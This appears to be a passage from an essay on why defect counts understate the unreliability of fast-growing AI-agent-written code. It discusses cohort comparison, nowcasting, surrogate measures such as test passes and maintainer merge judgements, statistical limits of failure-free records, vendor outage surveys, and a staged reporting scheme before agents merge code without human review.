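When a team's output grows quickly, most of its code is too young for its defects to have surfaced. If output has been doubling every D days for a long time and defects take a median of M days to surface, the share found so far is D ÷ (D + M). If the median is 300 days and output doubles every 90 days, the team has found 23% of its defects (90 ÷ 390). A team that had merged the same number of changes every day for two years would have found 52%. Even if both teams had the same true defect rate, the growing team would appear to have fewer than half as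 many defects per change. Anthropic's merges rose twelvefold between May and September 2026, doubling about every five weeks. At that pace, with the same 300-day median, the share found would be about 10%.

Companies also replace agents before the results arrive. If a company switches to a new version every 60 days, it will have found about 7% of a version's defects by the day it retires that version. By the time it has found about half of them, it will be using the sixth version.

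Teams that rely on incident reports then tend to credit or blame the wrong agent. For example, one version might introduce ten defects a month from January to June, and its replacement none from July to December. With the same 300-day median, the team would find about 11 defects in the first half of the year and 17 in the second. A chart of incidents by date would show them rising by about half after the switch to the defect-free version. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a careless agent that replaces a careful one will look good for its first few months.

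### Comparing code of the same age

To avoid these errors, a team can group changes into cohorts by the month they were merged and the agent version that wrote them. It can then trace each defect to the change that introduced it and compare the cohorts' defect rates at the same age, such as 90 days after merging. This way, a large number of new changes doesn't lower the measured defect rate of older ones, and an old agent's defects aren't attributed to the new agent.

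But matching ages would not have corrected the comparison of reviewed and unreviewed code, because those changes were already the same age. Cohorts remove differences in how long people have had to find defects, but not in how quickly they find them.

Short follow-up periods also miss defects that surface later. In one study of merged agent code listed by Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues checked lines after three days, one week and three weeks. With a median latency of 300 days, three weeks of follow-up would reveal less than 5% of the defects.

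In *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data*, Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi (2020) used more than 4,000 bugs from 19 Apache projects to test how badly undiscovered defects distort a ranking of 15 machine-learning methods for predicting which parts of a program are defective. They scored the methods once with the defects known at the time and once with defects discovered later. The two rankings were only slightly correlated, and the early data rarely identified the best method. Leaving out the most recent release improved several measures of accuracy by about 30%.

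Those methods predict defects in human-written code, but a ranking of coding agents relies on the same kind of incomplete record. The remedy, discarding recent releases, is harder to apply to agents. In one project, Storm, Ahluwalia and colleagues had to discard 18 of 36 releases to be confident that the rest had almost no undiscovered defects. A team that discarded the newest half of its code might have none left from the agent it wanted to assess.

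### Estimating the reports that haven't arrived

Epidemiologists have the same problem when an outbreak seems to be shrinking only because clinics haven't yet reported the latest cases. They correct for this with nowcasting, which estimates the current total from the incomplete count and the usual reporting delay. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for epidemic surveillance, traces its method to actuaries, who estimate insurance claims that nobody has filed yet.

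*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that starts with a "reporting triangle". Here is an invented triangle for defects, drawn up at the end of December. Each row is a batch of 1,000 changes merged at the start of the month.

| Merged in | Found within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months | Within 12 months |
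|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| April | 12 | 22 | 30 | |
| July | 8 | 14 | | |
| October | 12 | | | |

The team fills in the gaps from the batches that are old enough to show how counts grow:

1. Between three and six months, the first three batches grew from 30 known defects to 54, a factor of 1.8.
2. Between six and nine months, the January and April batches grew from 40 to 54, a factor of 1.35.
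3. Between nine and twelve months, the January batch grew from 24 to 30, a factor of 1.25.
4. The October batch has all three stages ahead of it, so its expected count after a year is 12 × 1.8 × 1.35 × 1.25, or about 36. The July batch should reach 24 and the April batch 38.

The latest counts for the four batches (30, 30, 14 and 12) look like rapid improvement, but the estimates (30, 38, 24 and 36) do not. The team can judge how far to trust the estimates by repeating the calculation with only the data available on earlier dates and comparing the results with what happened later. Johnson and colleagues calculate their uncertainty ranges this way.

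Their default setting uses a history three times as long as the longest delay. A team that followed defects for a year would need three years of merges, and few teams have used agents that long. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* points out that the longest delay also has to cover nearly all true delays. That is feasible when reports take weeks, but software defects can take much longer to find. Cabral, Minku and colleagues, quoted in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023), found that people took between one day and more than 11 years to discover them. A one-year triangle therefore estimates only the defects that people will find in the first year.

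The method also assumes that delays stay the same, which is false when a team stops reviewing. In the comparison of reviewed and unreviewed code, people found 18.8% of the reviewed code's defects within 30 days. A team that applied that percentage to the 3.3 known defects in its unreviewed code would estimate a total of 18, when the true number is 50. The reviewed code had 25, so the team would still wrongly conclude that the unreviewed code had fewer defects.

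### Treating silence as uncertainty

Tools that predict defective changes often have to decide when to count a change as clean. According to *IRJIT* (2022), they usually wait a fixed time and relabel the change if a defect turns up later. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise. But with a median latency of 300 days, 81% of defects would still be hidden at that point, and the tool would train on those changes as clean examples.

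A delayed-outcome model doesn't set a deadline. It gives each quiet change a probability of being defective, which falls as time passes. If p is the share of changes that are defective and F is the share of defects that people find by a given age, the probability for a change with no known defect is:

p(1 − F) ÷ (1 − pF)

If 5% of changes are defective and defects have a median latency of 300 days, the probability that a change is defective falls from 5% to 4.7% after 30 days without a detected defect, 4.1% after 90 days and 2.2% after a year. A month without a detected defect is therefore almost no evidence that the change is sound.

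To use the formula, a team has to know both the defect rate and the latency, and early data can't separate them. These three codebases would produce nearly identical records for three months:

| Defects in 1,000 changes | Median latency | Known after 30 days | After 90 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 days | 3.4 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 50 | 300 days | 3.3 | 9.4 | 28 |
| 100 | 600 days | 3.4 | 9.9 | 34 |

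No statistical method can tell these apart on day 90 from counts this small. The team needs a separate estimate of the defect rate, which it can get within weeks from a random audit with planted defects.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that late results make an estimate lag but don't bias it when the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome. The estimate becomes biased when the model's own decisions affect which outcomes people see. If an agent decides which changes a person should review, for instance, people will learn more about the changes it considered risky than about those it wrongly considered safe. Auditors can avoid this bias by choosing changes at random.

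### Can an early measure stand in for later failures?

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an early measure used in place of the outcome researchers care about. A trial might record whether a tumour shrinks because comparing survival would take years. Some surrogates have been badly misleading. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, but death rates were higher with two of the drugs than with a placebo. Although irregular heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, that didn't mean a drug that reduced them would save lives.

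Changes with many static-analysis warnings may fail more often than others, but an agent that produces fewer warnings won't necessarily produce fewer failures. To validate an early measure such as the warning count, a team would record it for several agent versions, follow each version's code for a year, and check whether the versions that scored better had fewer defects. Each version provides one data point, however many changes it wrote, so a team that tried six versions in a year would have only six data points.

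The most common early measure is whether the code passes its tests when it is merged, but this can be a weak measure. *Merged, Not Measured* found that most tests that came with agents' performance fixes also passed on the code before the fix, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench without knowing who had written them. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each one and, if not, whether the main problem was its quality, damage to other code or a failure to fix the issue.

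The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

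This is good evidence that passing a benchmark's tests doesn't make a patch acceptable, but it doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable ones. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. METR also found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only the best models at each date.

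Cognition, which makes Devin, has since built a benchmark around the same question, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers based tasks on their own projects and wrote criteria for what they would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These are average scores, not shares of patches that a maintainer would merge, so they can't be compared directly with METR's results.

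Some of the criteria concern latent defects. One kind checks whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. While preparing the tasks, Cognition often found overlooked cases in the projects' merged solutions, including a security vulnerability. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the original.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. METR found little of this in its sample, where only one of 27 issues had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

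METR and Cognition both compare tests with a maintainer's standards on the day of the change. A maintainer can also miss a fault that surfaces seven months later, and neither project followed the code after the change. Whether a change is mergeable is a better early measure than whether it passes the tests, but it has not yet been validated as a surrogate for reliability.

### How much does a year without failures prove?

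Even a long record without failures proves less than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence such a record can justify. They assume that failures happen at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a period t₀ without failures, the probability of a further period t without one is:

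t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. If an agent's code has run for 90 days without a severe failure, it has an even chance of running for another 90 days without one, and about a 20% chance (90 ÷ 455) of lasting another year.

The most critical systems must be more reliable than anyone could establish just by watching them run. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

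Other evidence, such as the record of earlier products, can raise the odds, but by less than one might hope. Suppose five previous versions of an agent all met a reliability target. By a similar calculation, the probability that the next version will meet it is only (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 86%, and this assumes that the new version resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity in software.

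Running many copies of the software accumulates operating hours faster, but the extra hours say more about reliability only if the copies meet different conditions. Ten thousand customers could use the parking app all summer and log millions of hours without a failure, but this wouldn't test how the app behaves on the night the clocks go back.

This limit matters most when rare failures cause most of the harm. Suppose 99 defects in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, for an average of about $10,100. Of the teams that find 28 defects in a year, about three-quarters would see no expensive ones and record an average of $100. Faults that rarely cause errors are also common. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

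Bishop, from the same City University research centre, argues that people can justify stronger claims about safety-critical software if they fix faults once they detect them and other safeguards stop a failure from becoming an accident. This supports part of the case for merging code unread, but it helps little if the first failure is a disaster.

### Surveys that blame AI code for outages

Companies that sell tools for checking or monitoring code have published several surveys about failures linked to AI.

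| Survey | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Qodo, March 2026 | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at US companies | 89% had at least one AI-related incident in production, and 25% a complete outage caused by AI-generated code |
| New Relic, 2026 | 200 technology decision-makers at US companies | 82% had a production failure linked to AI-generated code in six months |
| Undo, July and August 2026 | 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months |

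The figures come from Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, IT Brief UK's account of the New Relic survey, and *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which covers Undo's survey. They show that AI-related incidents are widespread, but not that AI code fails more often than human code, because none of them has a baseline.

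Outages were common before most companies used coding agents. In a 2024 survey of 1,000 technology executives, every respondent's company had lost revenue to outages in the past year, according to CIO Dive. Cockroach Labs' *The State of Resilience 2025* reports an average of 86 outages a year from the same survey, or 43 in six months. If AI code played a part in 4% of those outages, about 83% of companies would have at least one AI-linked outage in six months (1 − 0.96^43). Undo's result would therefore be unsurprising even if AI code were much safer than human code. This is a rough estimate because companies vary around the average.

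Company size creates a similar problem. Qodo found that 40% of companies with more than 10,000 employees had suffered a complete outage from AI code, and linked this to the fact that these companies use automated checks before merging less often. But they also run more software, so they have more chances of at least one outage.

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* comes closer to a comparison. Most respondents rated AI code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it was in use. Hidden defects could explain this, but so could teams shipping twice as much code of the same quality. According to New Relic's methodology, everyone surveyed worked at a company that used AI for software engineering, so there was no group without AI to compare them with.

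Respondents may also be wrong about the cause. In Undo's survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led their team to misdiagnose a problem. "Linked to AI" can also cover very different events. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, notes that Amazon attributed its large cloud outage of October 2025 to a fault in its automation, not to AI-written code. A separate case in Amazon's retail business involved bad advice from an AI tool rather than defective code written by it. Amazon said an engineer had followed advice that the tool took from an outdated internal page.

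A useful survey would ask companies for the number of incidents per 1,000 merged changes, with each incident traced to the change that introduced the fault, and with separate figures for agent and human code of the same age. Few companies could provide these figures today.

### What to report before giving an agent more freedom

A team that wants to let an agent merge more code without human review could publish the same short report on each cohort at three ages.

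| Age of the code | What to report | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | known defects, described as a minimum; a blind audit of a random sample, with the share of planted defects the auditors caught | restricting the agent, or continuing as before |
| 90 days | defects compared with earlier cohorts at 90 days; a nowcast for the first year, with the delays it assumes; the cost of the worst failure so far | more freedom on changes whose failures the team would notice quickly and could undo |
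| 365 days | defects by severity and latency; whether the 30-day audit and the nowcast were right | more freedom on riskier changes, if the audits agree and other safeguards limit the damage |

In the earlier comparison, an audit on day 30 would correctly show a higher defect rate in the unreviewed code. If auditors catch 75% of defects and sample 300 changes of each kind, they should find about 11 defects in the unreviewed code and 6 in the reviewed code. Correcting for the defects they miss gives rates of about 5% and 2.7%, close to the true 5% and 2.5%. But the difference between 11 and 6 could still be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would need to audit about 1,200 changes of each kind, so it would have to combine several cohorts.

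The 90-day report should show how much the nowcast would change if defects took two or three times as long to surface as they used to. If the agent looks acceptable only if the old delays still hold, and the team has since stopped reviewing its code, the nowcast can't justify giving the agent more freedom.

When a team switches to a new model, it has to wait again for defects to appear, because the old model's record is only indirect evidence about its replacement. The team can reduce this problem by giving a random tenth of its tasks to the old agent for a few months after each switch. Both agents' changes would then be exposed to the same users and traffic over the same dates, so the team could compare them at the same age without guessing what else had changed.
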